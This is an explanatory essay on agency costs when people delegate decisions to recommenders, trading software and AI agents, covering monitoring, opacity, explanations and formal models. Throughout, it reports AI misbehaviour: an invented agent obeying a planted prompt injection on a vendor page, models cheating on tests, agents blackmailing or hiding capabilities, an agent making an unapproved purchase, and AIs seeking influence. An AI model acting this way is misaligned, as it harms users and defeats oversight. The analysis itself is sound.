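# Agency costs and how users monitor the algorithms they delegate to

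## What agency costs are, and what changes when the agent is a machine

An agency cost is the loss a person or organisation bears because someone else decides or acts on its behalf. Economists developed the idea for relationships between people, such as shareholders and the managers who run their company. They call the party that delegates the principal and the party that carries out the task the agent. The agent can also be software, such as a recommender that picks films, a program that trades shares, or an AI system that pays a firm's bills. The software may not do what its user would have wanted, and checking whether it did takes time and money.

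How much the user loses depends on whether understanding the algorithm's decisions helps, what monitoring requires, and what the user can do once performance drifts from the user's preferences. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, call these losses algorithmic internalities because they fall on whoever chose to delegate. The term distinguishes them from harms to outsiders, such as people whom a police force targets based on biased crime data.

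### The three parts of the cost

The standard definition is the one that Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave for companies. In an agency relationship a principal engages an agent to perform some service and hands over some authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. The agency cost is then a sum:

agency cost = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

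Monitoring cost is what the principal spends to learn how the agent is performing and to control its behavior. Jensen and Meckling also count budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as monitoring. Bonding cost is what the agent spends to guarantee its own conduct. A manager might pay for an outside audit, or accept a contract that limits what he may decide, which is costly because it also rules out some profitable decisions. Residual loss is the monetary value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best.

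Jensen and Meckling's main example is an owner who runs a firm and sells 5% of the shares. Each dollar the firm spends on a plusher office now costs him only 95 cents, so he spends a little more on such things. He may also search less hard for new ventures, which they thought was the bigger problem. The new shareholders can audit him, but audits cost money, and past some point another dollar of auditing saves less than a dollar of loss. Some loss therefore remains even when everyone behaves sensibly. They argue that anyone who calls this loss waste is comparing the real world with one where it costs nothing to make agents obey. A user who delegates to software should aim for the lowest total of monitoring costs and losses from errors, which seldom means the fewest errors.

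Jensen and Meckling also showed that an owner who sells shares bears the cost of his own extravagance, because buyers who foresee it offer less for the shares. A software vendor would likewise bear the cost of its product's errors if customers could foresee them and paid less for the product, but customers who cannot foresee the errors bear the loss.

### Why checking stays incomplete

A principal cannot eliminate all losses by monitoring the agent. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in 1968, in a reply to Mark Pauly on moral hazard in health insurance (Mises Wire's *Moral Hazard* recounts the exchange). People choose an agent for knowledge they lack themselves, so "the principal can never hope completely to check the agent's performance" (quoted in Dowding and Taylor).

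Dowding and Taylor add that the point holds even when the principal knows as much as the agent. An engineer who takes her car to a garage may understand engines, but she still relies on the mechanic to look under the bonnet. If she watched every step, she might as well do the repair herself. Much ordinary use of AI is similar, since many people save time by delegating work they could do themselves.

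*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) later distinguished hidden action from hidden information. With hidden action, the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did. A patient, for example, cannot tell whether the physician was as diligent as possible, because luck also affects recovery. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but cannot judge whether it was the right one, because the agent chose it based on an observation the principal never made.

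One might object that software is different, because its owner could in principle record and read everything it does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper of 2026, answers that a view of an AI system's internal states would not reliably reveal what the system is aiming at. Watching also costs money, and without such costs there would be little reason to delegate at all. That second reply is Arrow's argument again, and it holds however good the tools for reading software become. (Secrecy, a user's lack of technical knowledge and sheer complexity each add obstacles of their own.)

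### What carries over to an algorithm

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Jensen and Meckling's three agency costs to artificial agents. They argue that software has no desire for leisure or a plush office, the usual cause of agency problems, but that the problems persist because of three gaps.

One source of agency costs is the objective the machine is given. Nobody can write down everything they want, and the agent pursues what someone wrote. An agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly can satisfy the instruction by closing complaints that nobody has resolved. Dowding and Taylor take much the same view of recommender algorithms. They argue that what looks like shirking is the gap between the user's true preferences and the algorithm's representation of them.

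The other two are Arrow's hidden information and hidden action, and Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate both with an invented case. A manufacturer lets an agent reorder supplies, up to 50,000 rupees an order. One vendor's catalogue page includes an instruction for any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent reads the page, drops the rival, and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The manufacturer sees the forty orders, but not the page or the agent's reasoning. A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed only one bad order.

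With every order at the cap, the overpayment comes to about 8,300 rupees an order, or some 333,000 in all. The cap limited the loss on each order, but nothing limited the number of orders. In Jensen and Meckling's scheme, a cap that the user sets counts as monitoring, while one that the vendor builds in counts as bonding. The old definition of bonding needs a slight change here because software has no money to spend on guarantees, so someone on its side, usually the vendor, has to pay for them.

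Human agents are also guided by standards that a written objective leaves out. Arrow observed that patients do not pay physicians by results, although the theory would suggest it. Patients instead rely largely on physicians' professional ethics and concern for their reputation. Similarly, superiors judge executives by criteria that no one could have stated in advance. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) argues that AI agents have no such built-in common sense and standards to fall back on when an instruction is ambiguous. Training can supply some of these, but the user then depends on how well the training worked.

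### Whether rewards do anything

The textbook remedy for managers is pay that rises with results. Darapaneni and colleagues write that incentive pay "has no purchase" with software, which leaves monitoring and bonding. Experiments on language models mostly support this. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered models tips and threatened them, and found no meaningful effect on hard academic benchmarks. Performance on individual questions sometimes changed a lot, but nobody could predict which questions would be affected.

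Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared the effects of mentioning incentives in the prompt and changing the agent's resources, in 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks of the kind a personal assistant gets. Mentioning incentives had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources allotted to the agent raised success on the hardest family of tasks from 60% to 100%, but at 4.8 times the cost, so success per dollar fell by about 65%. Su counts such an allocation as an incentive if it depends on the agent's record and the agent's decisions respond to it. A simpler interpretation of this result is that more computing improves the work.

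What users say to a model can still change how it behaves. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a 2026 study of cheating by AI models, found that the three models that cheated did so at about the same rate under a threat of shutdown (67%) as without pressure (68%). Repeated failure and criticism raised the rate to 86%. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it suggests that a frustrated user who scolds an agent may make it cheat more.

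The claim that software has no interests is an assumption. Dowding and Taylor make it explicitly, treating algorithms as having objectives but not forming preferences of their own or deliberately hiding them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are less sure. They point to AI agents that have worked against their users' goals, some by blackmail and others by concealing what they could do, and say that an agent's response to incentives depends on its training.

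The company behind the agent has interests of its own, and payment can influence what it does. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that a provider who charges by the token (the small unit of text in which models read and write) gains from wordy answers, while one who charges a flat subscription gains from cheaper, worse ones. They propose payment by results, and describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which the user cannot see which of three models of differing strength the provider has run. The best contract first checks the length of the answer, which costs nothing. It pays 3 cents for a long answer with no further inspection, and 47 cents for a short one if a costly comparison finds it good. The user does 14% better than under the best simpler contract. That figure rests on benchmark data and assumes a provider who maximises profit, so it shows what such a contract could achieve.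 It doesn't show whether real vendors would sign one, and an individual subscriber has little power to ask for it.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Because users mostly can't motivate an algorithm with incentive pay, their main choice is how closely to stay involved. Dowding and Taylor borrow three terms from Ivanov (2023) for this. A human is in the loop when the algorithm recommends and the human decides. A human is on the loop when the algorithm decides and the human can override it. A human is out of the loop when nobody can override individual decisions, although the user may still change or replace the algorithm later.

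A user in the loop must attend to every decision, so monitoring costs rise with volume. A user on the loop spends less attention, but the power to override helps only if they notice a bad decision in time. A user out of the loop can only judge the algorithm by its results. The forty orders resulted from the manufacturer's monthly review, which in effect left it out of the loop for a month at a time.

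More human involvement can make an algorithm's decisions better or worse. Dowding and Taylor cite one study in which doctors and an algorithm together classified suspected skin cancers more accurately than either did alone. In another study they cite, people who could overrule a machine's judgements about whether someone was lying made those judgements less accurate. In cases like the second, the firm pays for checking that increases errors.

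### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose an AI agent pays 200 invoices a week for a firm and gets 2% of them, or four, wrong. Each error costs the firm $150. If nobody checks the payments, the firm loses $600 a week, all of it residual loss.

Now the firm has a clerk spend two minutes checking each invoice before it is paid. The checks take 400 minutes and cost about $267 at $40 an hour. The clerk catches 70% of the errors, and each catch saves the full $150, so the residual loss falls to $180 and the total to about $447. Checking is worth it here, though more than one error a week still gets through. It would not be worth it if the clerk caught fewer than about 44% of the errors.

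The clerk is also an agent, and the firm cannot see how much effort the clerk puts into checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a 2026 paper on people who work with an AI assistant, models this situation. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs, with probability p, and the human misses the error, with probability 1 − q(e), where e is the human's effort. For the invoices, the probability of a wrong output is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. The paper addresses a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025): under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive grows rapidly as the AI gets more accurate.

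The invoices show why. Suppose the firm pays the clerk only a bonus for each invoice that ends up correct. Careful checking raises the chance of a correct invoice only from 98% to 99.4%. If the clerk values the two minutes it takes at $1.33, the bonus has to reach about $95 an invoice before checking is worth more to the clerk than approving everything unchecked. If the agent's error rate halves, the required bonus doubles to about $190. An hourly wage avoids this expense, but the firm then pays for the clerk's time whether or not the clerk is attentive.

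Suppose next that the agent states, with each payment, which purchase order it matched and why it accepted the amount. The clerk now needs one minute instead of two. If the clerk still catches 70% of the errors, the weekly total drops to about $313. But a plausible explanation may also lead the clerk to check the invoice less carefully. If the catch rate falls to 30%, the total rises to about $553.

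| Arrangement | Checking cost | Errors missed per week | Residual loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | 4 | $600 | $600 |
| Checking, no explanation | $267 | 1.2 | $180 | $447 |
| Checking with explanation, 70% caught | $133 | 1.2 | $180 | $313 |
| Checking with explanation, 30% caught | $133 | 2.8 | $420 | $553 |

The explanation pays for itself as long as the clerk still catches at least 48% of the errors. The firm may have trouble telling whether he does, because its checking bill halves in both the good case and the bad one, and in the bad case the clerk reports fewer errors, which makes the agent seem to have improved. Even the bad case is $47 a week better than no checking, so a firm that compares only those two will be satisfied with a worse arrangement than it had before. Whether the firm gains from explanations therefore depends on how much they lower the catch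 rate, if at all.

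## Why opacity raises agency costs, and how far understanding lowers them

For many delegated decisions, users have nothing as convenient to compare as the purchase order a clerk uses to check an invoice. Someone who lets a program pick a film, a supplier or a share can try to find out why the program picked it, or wait to see how the choice turns out. Opacity, meaning whatever keeps the user from finding out why, raises agency costs because the user spends more on monitoring and still misses errors that a better-informed user would have caught.

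### Secrecy, lack of knowledge and complexity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and character of the algorithms. Dowding and Taylor build their argument on this distinction.

Companies keep algorithms secret from competitors, and sometimes from customers who might think less of the product if they knew how it worked. A more legitimate reason for secrecy is to prevent gaming, since spammers could get round a spam filter if they knew its rules. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* argues that this danger is smaller than companies suggest. People can game an algorithm only if they can easily alter the features it relies on, and gaming does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision. An applicant who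 pays off her debts to raise her credit score, for example, has also become a better risk. The article *algorithmic opacity as a principal agent problem* adds that companies have few good reasons for complete secrecy, because they can disclose in part, in stages, or only to certain audiences.

Dowding and Taylor point out that software allows a remedy for secrecy that people do not. A vendor can give its code and data to a trusted auditor, but nobody can inspect a mechanic's thoughts to check that he is honest. The remedy helps only if the auditor can understand the code and data. Most users could not, even if the vendor published everything, but they can hire an expert who can, much as a car owner can pay for a second opinion.

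Hiring an expert is not enough when an algorithm is opaque because of its complexity. According to Dowding and Taylor, ChatGPT performs about 175 billion calculations to choose its next word. A person doing one calculation a second without a break would need about 5,500 years to work through them. Watching every step would mean redoing the work, as in the example of the engineer and her mechanic.

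Even with enough time, an expert could follow every one of a learning algorithm's steps and still not know what they mean, because the patterns the algorithm finds need not match any category that people use. Burrell writes that the machine builds its representation of a decision "without regard for human comprehension" (quoted in Dowding and Taylor).

### Information that nobody has

In a typical agency problem, the agent has information that the principal lacks. ScienceNordic gives the example of the trader Nick Leeson, who tried to cover his losses with ever riskier deals until he brought down a bank more than 200 years old. His employers did not know what he was doing. Audits, disclosure duties and well-designed pay are all meant to get the agent's information to the principal.

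Dowding and Taylor argue that when a system is complex, no one has an explanation to pass on to the user. They imagine a user who can see all the code and data and has the expertise to read them. This user still cannot say why the system made a particular choice, and neither can the engineers who built it. Dowding and Taylor therefore describe the problem as an absence of information, unlike the usual agency problem, in which one party has more information than the other.

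*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the same gap in the law. A human agent has a legal duty to make reasonable efforts to tell the principal relevant facts that the agent knows or should know. It is unclear how to apply that duty to an AI agent, because scientists have not yet settled how to establish what such a system "knows".

Dowding and Taylor add that a principal can at least question a human agent and try to follow the agent's reasoning. This contrast with algorithms has weakened since 2024, because users can now question an AI agent about its work. Kolt notes that developers can also read the intermediate reasoning an AI agent writes out before it acts, but cites research showing that this reasoning might not reflect what actually produced the decision.

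### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A wrong reason can go unnoticed for a long time. Dowding and Taylor imagine a user who believes she picks exciting action films. The algorithm finds that pictures of flames, smoke or damaged buildings predict her choices better. Most action films come with such pictures, so she gets action films and has nothing to complain about.

Suppose the service has 100 action films, 90 of them with flames on the poster, and five other films with flames. An algorithm that recommends every film with flames will recommend 95 titles, of which 90 (95%) are action films. The service then buys a new catalogue with many war documentaries and disaster dramas. This adds 60 films with flames on the poster, only 15 of them action films. The share of action films among all recommendations falls to 105 out of 155, or 68%, and among the new recommendations it is 25%. The algorithm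 has not changed, but the user's good opinion of it, though accurate at the time, was based on the old catalogue.

She would have learned of the risk on the first day from an explanation that mentioned the flames, but no record of past results, however long, could have revealed it. Understanding is most useful to users who expect to give an algorithm new kinds of work.

Dowding and Taylor also consider a user who tends to choose items from the middle of a list. She has no reason for the habit and might disown it if someone pointed it out, but it predicts her choices. An algorithm can therefore match her behavior closely and still serve her badly, even if the range of choices never widens. Dowding and Taylor want algorithms to serve people's higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about which of their own preferences to act on. For example, if someone wishes she watched more classic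 films, an algorithm doesn't help her by correctly predicting that she won't.

Traders have a similar difficulty with more money at stake. *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) draws on 213 interviews with people in the industry and compares systems that follow human rules with systems that learn their own. Firms lacked insight into how and why some of the learning systems arrived at their trading rules. Borch also found that the risks from this missing knowledge changed, particularly for dramatic shifts in the market. He concludes that machine learning both intensifies the principal-agent problems of finance and changes their form. The University of Copenhagen's notice of his later book, *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), describes such systems as increasingly opaque even to their designers.

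Interviews show that the problem affects trading firms as well as amateurs, even though the firms have the code, the expertise and a strong financial motive to understand their own systems. Interviews cannot measure the losses.

### What understanding costs

Dowding and Taylor argue that a better understanding of how an algorithm decides "tends to reduce agency costs", though they don't measure the effect and they note several limits to the claim. They list three ways to gain this understanding, which differ in what they give the user.

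| Route | How it works | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The vendor uses a model simple enough for a trained person to read | The actual rule behind each decision | Sometimes less accurate |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Researchers reverse-engineer a complex model | An account of the processes inside it | Needs specialists |
| Post-hoc explanation | The system gives a reason for a decision without tracing every cause | A reason that a lay user can follow | Incomplete, and possibly wrong |

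If the film recommender were an interpretable model, a reader would see that flames on the poster add to a film's score. Researchers who took a complex model apart might find a component that responds to flames. A post-hoc explanation might read only "because you like action films". The user already believes that, so she would accept it and not learn that the flames affected the score. Post-hoc explanations are the easiest of the three for ordinary users to follow, but also the most likely to reassure them wrongly. Later experiments test how often this happens.

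Interpretable models avoid that danger, but some tasks need more complex ones. Dowding and Taylor expect accuracy and readability to conflict at times. They cite Rudin's (2019) reply that complex models are not generally more accurate. They accept this but maintain that strictly requiring interpretability would rule out some valuable uses.

Even where the conflict is real, a less accurate model can be the better choice, because the user pays for checking as well as for errors. The invoice firm paid about $447 a week for an agent that got 2% of its invoices wrong and took two minutes an invoice to check. Suppose a simpler program gets 3% wrong, but its rules are plain enough that the clerk checks each invoice in one minute and catches 80% of the errors. The weekly total is then about $313, and the simpler program stays cheaper until its error rate passes roughly 5%. If the clerk catches only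 70% of the errors, as before, it stays cheaper up to an error rate of about 3.5%.

### Explaining before acting

Most explanations come after the decision, when the money may already be gone. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose that AI agents also explain themselves before they do anything irreversible. In their example, a user tells an agent that a document is urgent and must reach an office by nine the next morning. The agent picks the most expensive courier and reports a charge of $150. If the agent had first said that it was choosing this courier because the matter was urgent and the user had set no price limit, the user could have set one.

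Desai and Riedl warn that such explanations may not match how the system really works, and that a poorly designed one can create unearned trust. This problem affects the proposal less than it affects explanations given after the fact, because an advance notice contains a plan as well as a reason. The user may be unable to verify the reason, but can still object to a $150 courier and later check whether the agent kept to the plan.

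An agent's notice helps only if the user receives it. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* reporter whose agent nevertheless spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking. He learned of the purchase from his credit card company. They also warn that an agent that asks about everything will frustrate its user. They consider it an open research question whether an agent should explain itself while planning, before each step or at the end.

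### The double agent

Usually a company supplies the algorithm, which then serves two principals, the company and the user, rather than the one assumed so far. Dowding and Taylor call such an algorithm a "double agent", a term they borrow from Andeweg's work on government ministers (2000). The user gives the company money, data or attention, and the company builds an algorithm that also serves its own ends. A shopping site, for example, can steer customers to products with a higher markup. The company that deploys the algorithm can take advantage of a customer's ignorance, although the algorithm cannot do so on its own initiative.

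The chain of delegation can be longer, and at every link someone depends on work they cannot fully see. Kim (2020) applied the theory to officials who rely on private companies' algorithms, managers who rely on computer scientists, and computer scientists who rely on the algorithms they create. Dowding and Taylor build on Kim's work and add the user.

The company does not fully understand its algorithm either. The algorithm's complexity produces errors, some of which hurt the user and some the company. A user who gets a bad recommendation therefore cannot tell whether the company steered her or the algorithm made a mistake. If it was a mistake, complaining may help, because the company would like to fix mistakes that drive customers away, but she may do better to leave if the company is steering her for profit, since it has no wish to stop. The company can also take advantage of her uncertainty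 by passing off steering as a mistake.

Over many decisions, honest errors should favor the company about as often as they hurt it, while steering should favor it nearly every time. A single user seldom sees enough cases to notice the difference. *algorithmic opacity as a principal agent problem* proposes a similar legal test, in which lopsided patterns of error would create a presumption that the company must disclose more.

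Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, extend the problem to AI agents that search, negotiate and buy. They use the term "shadow principals" for the other parties that influence the agent's objectives, which may include the model's developer, the platform and advertisers. If agents do the browsing, fewer people see ads on websites, and Stocker and Lehr expect some advertisers to pay to influence the agents instead. Because the user gives the instructions, she has the illusion that she alone controls the agent. They also note that users with enough skill and data can build or customize their own agents, so the people least able to detect hidden influence are also the most exposed to it.

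Some of this influence is written into the models' rules. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's model specification, which Desai and Riedl discuss, ranked the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. In one of its examples, a shop's AI assistant properly declined to help a customer buy a competitor's product. Desai and Riedl observe that an agent under such rules is legally the shop's agent, not the customer's. They want developers to train loyalty to the user alongside helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

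### Can results show that an agent could have done better?

Dowding and Taylor conclude that users need evaluation more than explanation. Airline passengers fly without understanding aircraft because they trust safety standards and the people who enforce them. No expert understands a learned algorithm as fully as this comparison suggests, so outsiders would have to test it by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs. Users could then rely on ratings and on the experience of people who use other systems, provided there are several to choose from, a condition Kim calls algorithmic pluralism.

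An example from Desai and Riedl puts the conclusion to the test. A user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. It buys one with every feature she wanted for $350. She is $100 under her limit and satisfied. Another shop had the identical model for $300, but the agent preferred a vendor with a commitment against animal cruelty, in line with values from its training. In a worse variant, the company behind the agent has a deal with the dearer shop. (The example is invented, but they mention a real AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission.)

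The agent succeeded if judged by its results alone. The $50 loss appears only when somebody compares the offer the agent took with the cheaper one. Dowding and Taylor concede the general point that a user can tell from outcomes that her life is better with the algorithm than before, but not "whether it could be better still" or how far the company is exploiting her. She therefore needs a benchmark as well as a result to evaluate the algorithm, and benchmarks cost money.

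Suppose she makes 20 such purchases a year, and comparing prices for one takes an hour of her time, worth $40. If the agent overpays by $50 every time, she loses $1,000 a year, and a single comparison would reveal it. If it overpays on only two of the 20, she loses $100. Checking two purchases at random would cost $80 and have about a one in five chance of catching either overpayment, so she would do better not to check. Individual users are therefore unlikely to catch occasional steering, but a comparison service can, because it spreads the cost over thousands of users.

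A truthful explanation would have exposed the overpayment without the user having to compare prices. If the agent had mentioned the shop's stance on animal cruelty, she could have decided whether it was worth $50 to her. But if the agent chose the shop for a commission, the company has a motive to leave that out of the explanation, and she has to compare prices again.

Many shoppers can use the same price comparison, but Dowding and Taylor admit that general ratings have limited value for someone who wants to know whether an algorithm fits her own higher-order preferences. The algorithm may also change those preferences. Stocker and Lehr stress that personalized systems shape their users' goals while adapting to them. A user whose tastes have shifted toward what the algorithm offers will report that it has improved.

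Dowding and Taylor's conclusion thus holds best for stable tasks where users can compare several providers on a common measure, such as price. It is weaker for the film recommender, whose results were good only until the catalogue changed, and for tasks where nobody knows what a better result would have looked like.

### Agents that act faster than anyone can watch

AI agents take on more of those tasks. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not specify the platform, the products or how to sell them. The final profit would not show whether another plan would have earned more, or whether the agent treated customers fairly. Kolt argues that a goal that is hard to express as a measure beforehand is usually just as hard to measure afterwards.

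He doubts that the usual remedies will work. Incentives address motivation, but an AI agent often fails for lack of competence, as when a customer service agent gets an unfamiliar question and misstates the company's policy. Giving the agent its own interest in money, so that pay would influence it, would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Monitoring is expensive when an agent works faster than people can read, and the agent may make mistakes that a supervisor would not think to look for. Other AI systems used as monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Dismissal, the ordinary sanction against a bad agent, may be costly if a business has come to depend on the agent.

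Desai and Riedl argue, against Kolt, that software makes it possible to monitor an agent better than one person can monitor another. Agents also have to go through other companies' software interfaces, which can require identification and limit the number of requests. Kolt partly agrees, noting that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of everything they do and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people.

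The two positions are compatible if one separates Arrow's hidden action from his hidden information. Complete logs greatly reduce the problem of hidden action. A log would have listed all forty of the manufacturer's overpriced orders and the catalogue page that caused them. But it might not have shown why the agent obeyed the page, and somebody would still have had to read the log before the end of the month.

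### Who gains from the gap

Kolt's comparison with human agents does not settle whether a machine can profit at its user's expense. Economists call such a profit an agency rent. It is the amount an agent gains, beyond what it would take to get the job done, because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly. If a mechanic works two hours and bills for three, the pay for the third hour is an agency rent.

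Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed about whether AI systems will earn such rents on a large scale. Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some come to seek influence. Hanson took this to imply enormous agency rents. He argued that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks AI will differ radically from the many agency relationships economists have studied. Christiano replied that his scenario requires only rents of ordinary size. In that scenario, the main harm comes later, once AI systems have used those rents to gain more influence over the future than people have.

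Existing models do not settle the matter. Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and hardly any describe a principal who is less capable than the agent. It is also unclear whether poor monitoring creates rents by itself, since agents competing for the same job may bid their pay down until no rents are left. AI systems are cheap to copy, which should increase competition and lower rents, while harder tasks and harder monitoring push rents up.

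With current products, a user's loss often brings the agent no rent. When the film recommender suggests a dull documentary because of the flames on its poster, the user bears a residual loss but nobody profits. When a shopping agent pays $350 for a $300 phonograph because of a commission, the company behind the agent collects the rent. The agent itself could earn a rent only if it had something to keep, such as spare computing time, and continued running after the task was done.

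## Formal models of how much to understand and how much to check

Dowding and Taylor hold that understanding an algorithm tends to lower agency costs, but they give no way to calculate by how much, or when the money would be better spent on checking the algorithm's output. Several formal models do this by having a user weigh the cost of an explanation or inspection against the errors it prevents. Most of the numbers are invented, so the models show which quantities matter but not how large real losses are.

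### Explaining part of an algorithm

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study an overseer who relies on an algorithm that someone else builds. The overseer might be a company whose hiring manager scores job applicants, or a hospital that buys a screening tool from a vendor. The algorithm is too complex for the overseer to understand, so she sees only a linear regression of its predictions on a few of its inputs. She can require a particular result from this regression, but she cannot restrict anything it leaves out. The builder wants to minimize the average squared prediction error, while the overseer wants something slightly different, such as less weight on one input.

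Their first result is that the overseer controls the explained part completely and the builder does as he likes with the rest. A case with two inputs shows why. Each applicant either has a degree (x₁ = 1) or does not (x₁ = 0), and either has a gap in the résumé (x₂ = 1) or does not. Half of the applicants have a degree, a share q have a gap, and the two are independent. Any scoring rule that uses these inputs, however complex, has the form

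f = θ₀ + θ₁(x₁ − ½) + θ₂(x₂ − q) + θ₁₂(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − q)

The last term allows a gap to count differently for people with degrees. Because each input has its average subtracted, the four terms are uncorrelated. The average squared difference between the score f and the builder's ideal score (marked with a star) therefore splits into four separate pieces:

(θ₀ − θ₀\*)² + ¼(θ₁ − θ₁\*)² + q(1 − q)(θ₂ − θ₂\*)² + ¼q(1 − q)(θ₁₂ − θ₁₂\*)²

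Suppose the explanation covers only degrees, so the company sees θ₀ and θ₁ and dictates both. Neither number appears in the last two pieces, so the builder's best choice is still to set θ₂ and θ₁₂ to his own ideal. The general case works the same way, because a regression's residuals are uncorrelated with its inputs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of applicants have a gap. The most accurate score deducts 3 points for a gap, and the manager who builds the algorithm wants that deduction. The company wants a smaller one but agrees with the manager on how to score degrees, and the two inputs do not interact. The company's loss is then 0.21 times the square of the difference between the deduction it wants and the deduction it gets.

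| Policy | Company wants 2 points off | 1 point off | No deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model, explanation covers degrees | 0.21 | 0.84 | 1.89 |
| Simple model that scores degrees only | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Complex model, explanation covers gaps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation of degrees is accurate but useless, because the two sides never disagreed about degrees. The simple model, which is fully transparent, does better than the complex model with an explanation of degrees only if the company wants to deduct less than 1.5 points. In that range, the disagreement about gaps is larger than the deduction the company wants.

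Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Requiring full transparency is inefficient whenever a regression on a few inputs leaves a smaller error for the disagreement between overseer and builder than for the overseer's ideal rule. Simple models therefore make sense when the disagreement is very large or hard to detect, or when a simple rule would lose little. If gaps actually did count differently for people with degrees, and both sides wanted the score to reflect that, the simple model would lose this information too, and the case for it would be weaker.

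A simple model can even create a disagreement between the hospital and the vendor. Suppose they agree on how likely each kind of patient is to be ill, but the hospital treats more old people than the vendor's data contain. A flexible model can predict well for every kind of patient, so this difference doesn't matter. With a simple model, better predictions for some kinds of patient means worse predictions for others, and the vendor will choose the balance that suits its own sample. This argument assumes plentiful data, and it fails if the hospital treats a kind of patient that the vendor's data lack.

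### Aiming the explanation

Many explanation tools are designed to summarize an algorithm's average behavior as fully as possible. In the two-input case, if degrees and gaps have equally large effects on the score, the best summary covers degrees, because they vary more across applicants (a variance of 0.25, against 0.21 for gaps). Gaps then go unmonitored, even though they are the only input in dispute. Blattner and colleagues show that the best explanation for the overseer covers the inputs that best predict the disagreement. The film recommender's "because you like action films" has the same fault as the summary of degrees, since it describes the average behavior well but leaves out the posters.

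They tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. A simulated lender predicted repayment from more than 500 inputs, using boosted trees (many small decision trees added together). The simulated regulator's goal was similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants. With no constraint, the approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for non-minority applicants. Forcing the lender to use a simple model cut the gap by only 1.0 point, to about 3.5, and made the predictions considerably worse. A complex model with an explanation of its average behavior left a gap of 0.9 points, and an explanation focused on group differences brought the gap close to zero, while the predictions stayed good.

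The gap harms applicants and not the regulator, but the test shows how much control an explanation can give. Most of the improvement came from having any explanation the regulator could act on, and targeting it at her concern closed the rest of the gap. The lender in this test also obeyed the constraint exactly, and the regulator knew what she was worried about. Individual users often don't know what to worry about, and a viewer who has never thought about posters cannot ask for an explanation that covers them. A shopper who suspects that commissions influence her agent can ask about them, and by this model's logic she would learn more from the answer than from a general account of how the agent ranks shops.

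### Can seeing more make the user worse off?

In the models so far, an explanation has been useless at worst. A classic result, summarized in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a reason to expect this: a more informative signal allows better decisions for any objective. Someone who decides alone can always ignore what she learns.

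In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström moved from a lone decision-maker to a principal who pays an agent for results. Results depend on luck as well as effort, so the agent wants compensation for the risk of being paid by results. Holmström showed that any additional signal has value if it carries information about the agent's effort that the result does not already contain. For example, a patient who could see how many tests the physician ran could reward diligence without making the whole fee depend on recovery.

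Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) reached the opposite conclusion for an expert who cares about his reputation for ability. Prat distinguished information about an action's consequences from information about the action itself. If the principal sees the action, the expert has a reason to ignore his private information and do what the principal expects an able expert to do.

In a simple example, an adviser must choose between A and B, and A is right 60% of the time. Half of all advisers are able and get a hint that is always correct. The other half get a hint no better than a coin toss, and nobody, including the advisers, knows who is able. When an adviser's hint points to B, B is right two times in three, so the client wants him to choose it. He will choose it if she judges him by whether he turned out to be right, and advisers as a group will then be right 75% of the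 time.

Now suppose the client judges the adviser by his choice, before the results are in. If advisers followed their hints, the able ones would choose A 60% of the time and the others 50%, so choosing A makes an adviser look more able. Every adviser then chooses A. They are right 60% of the time, and the client can no longer tell the able ones from the rest.

The two results differ because Holmström's principal can commit in advance to how pay depends on each signal, so an extra signal only adds to her options. Prat's principal draws conclusions from whatever she sees and cannot credibly promise to ignore it.

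Prat's mechanism requires an agent that adapts its choices to how an observer will judge them. A film recommender with fixed weights recommends the same films whether or not anybody reads its code, so inspecting it does not distort its choices. But its vendor may later retrain it. If users rate an agent's plans before they know the results, and the vendor trains the next version on those ratings, training will favor plans that look competent over unusual plans that work, even if the agent has no concern for its reputation.

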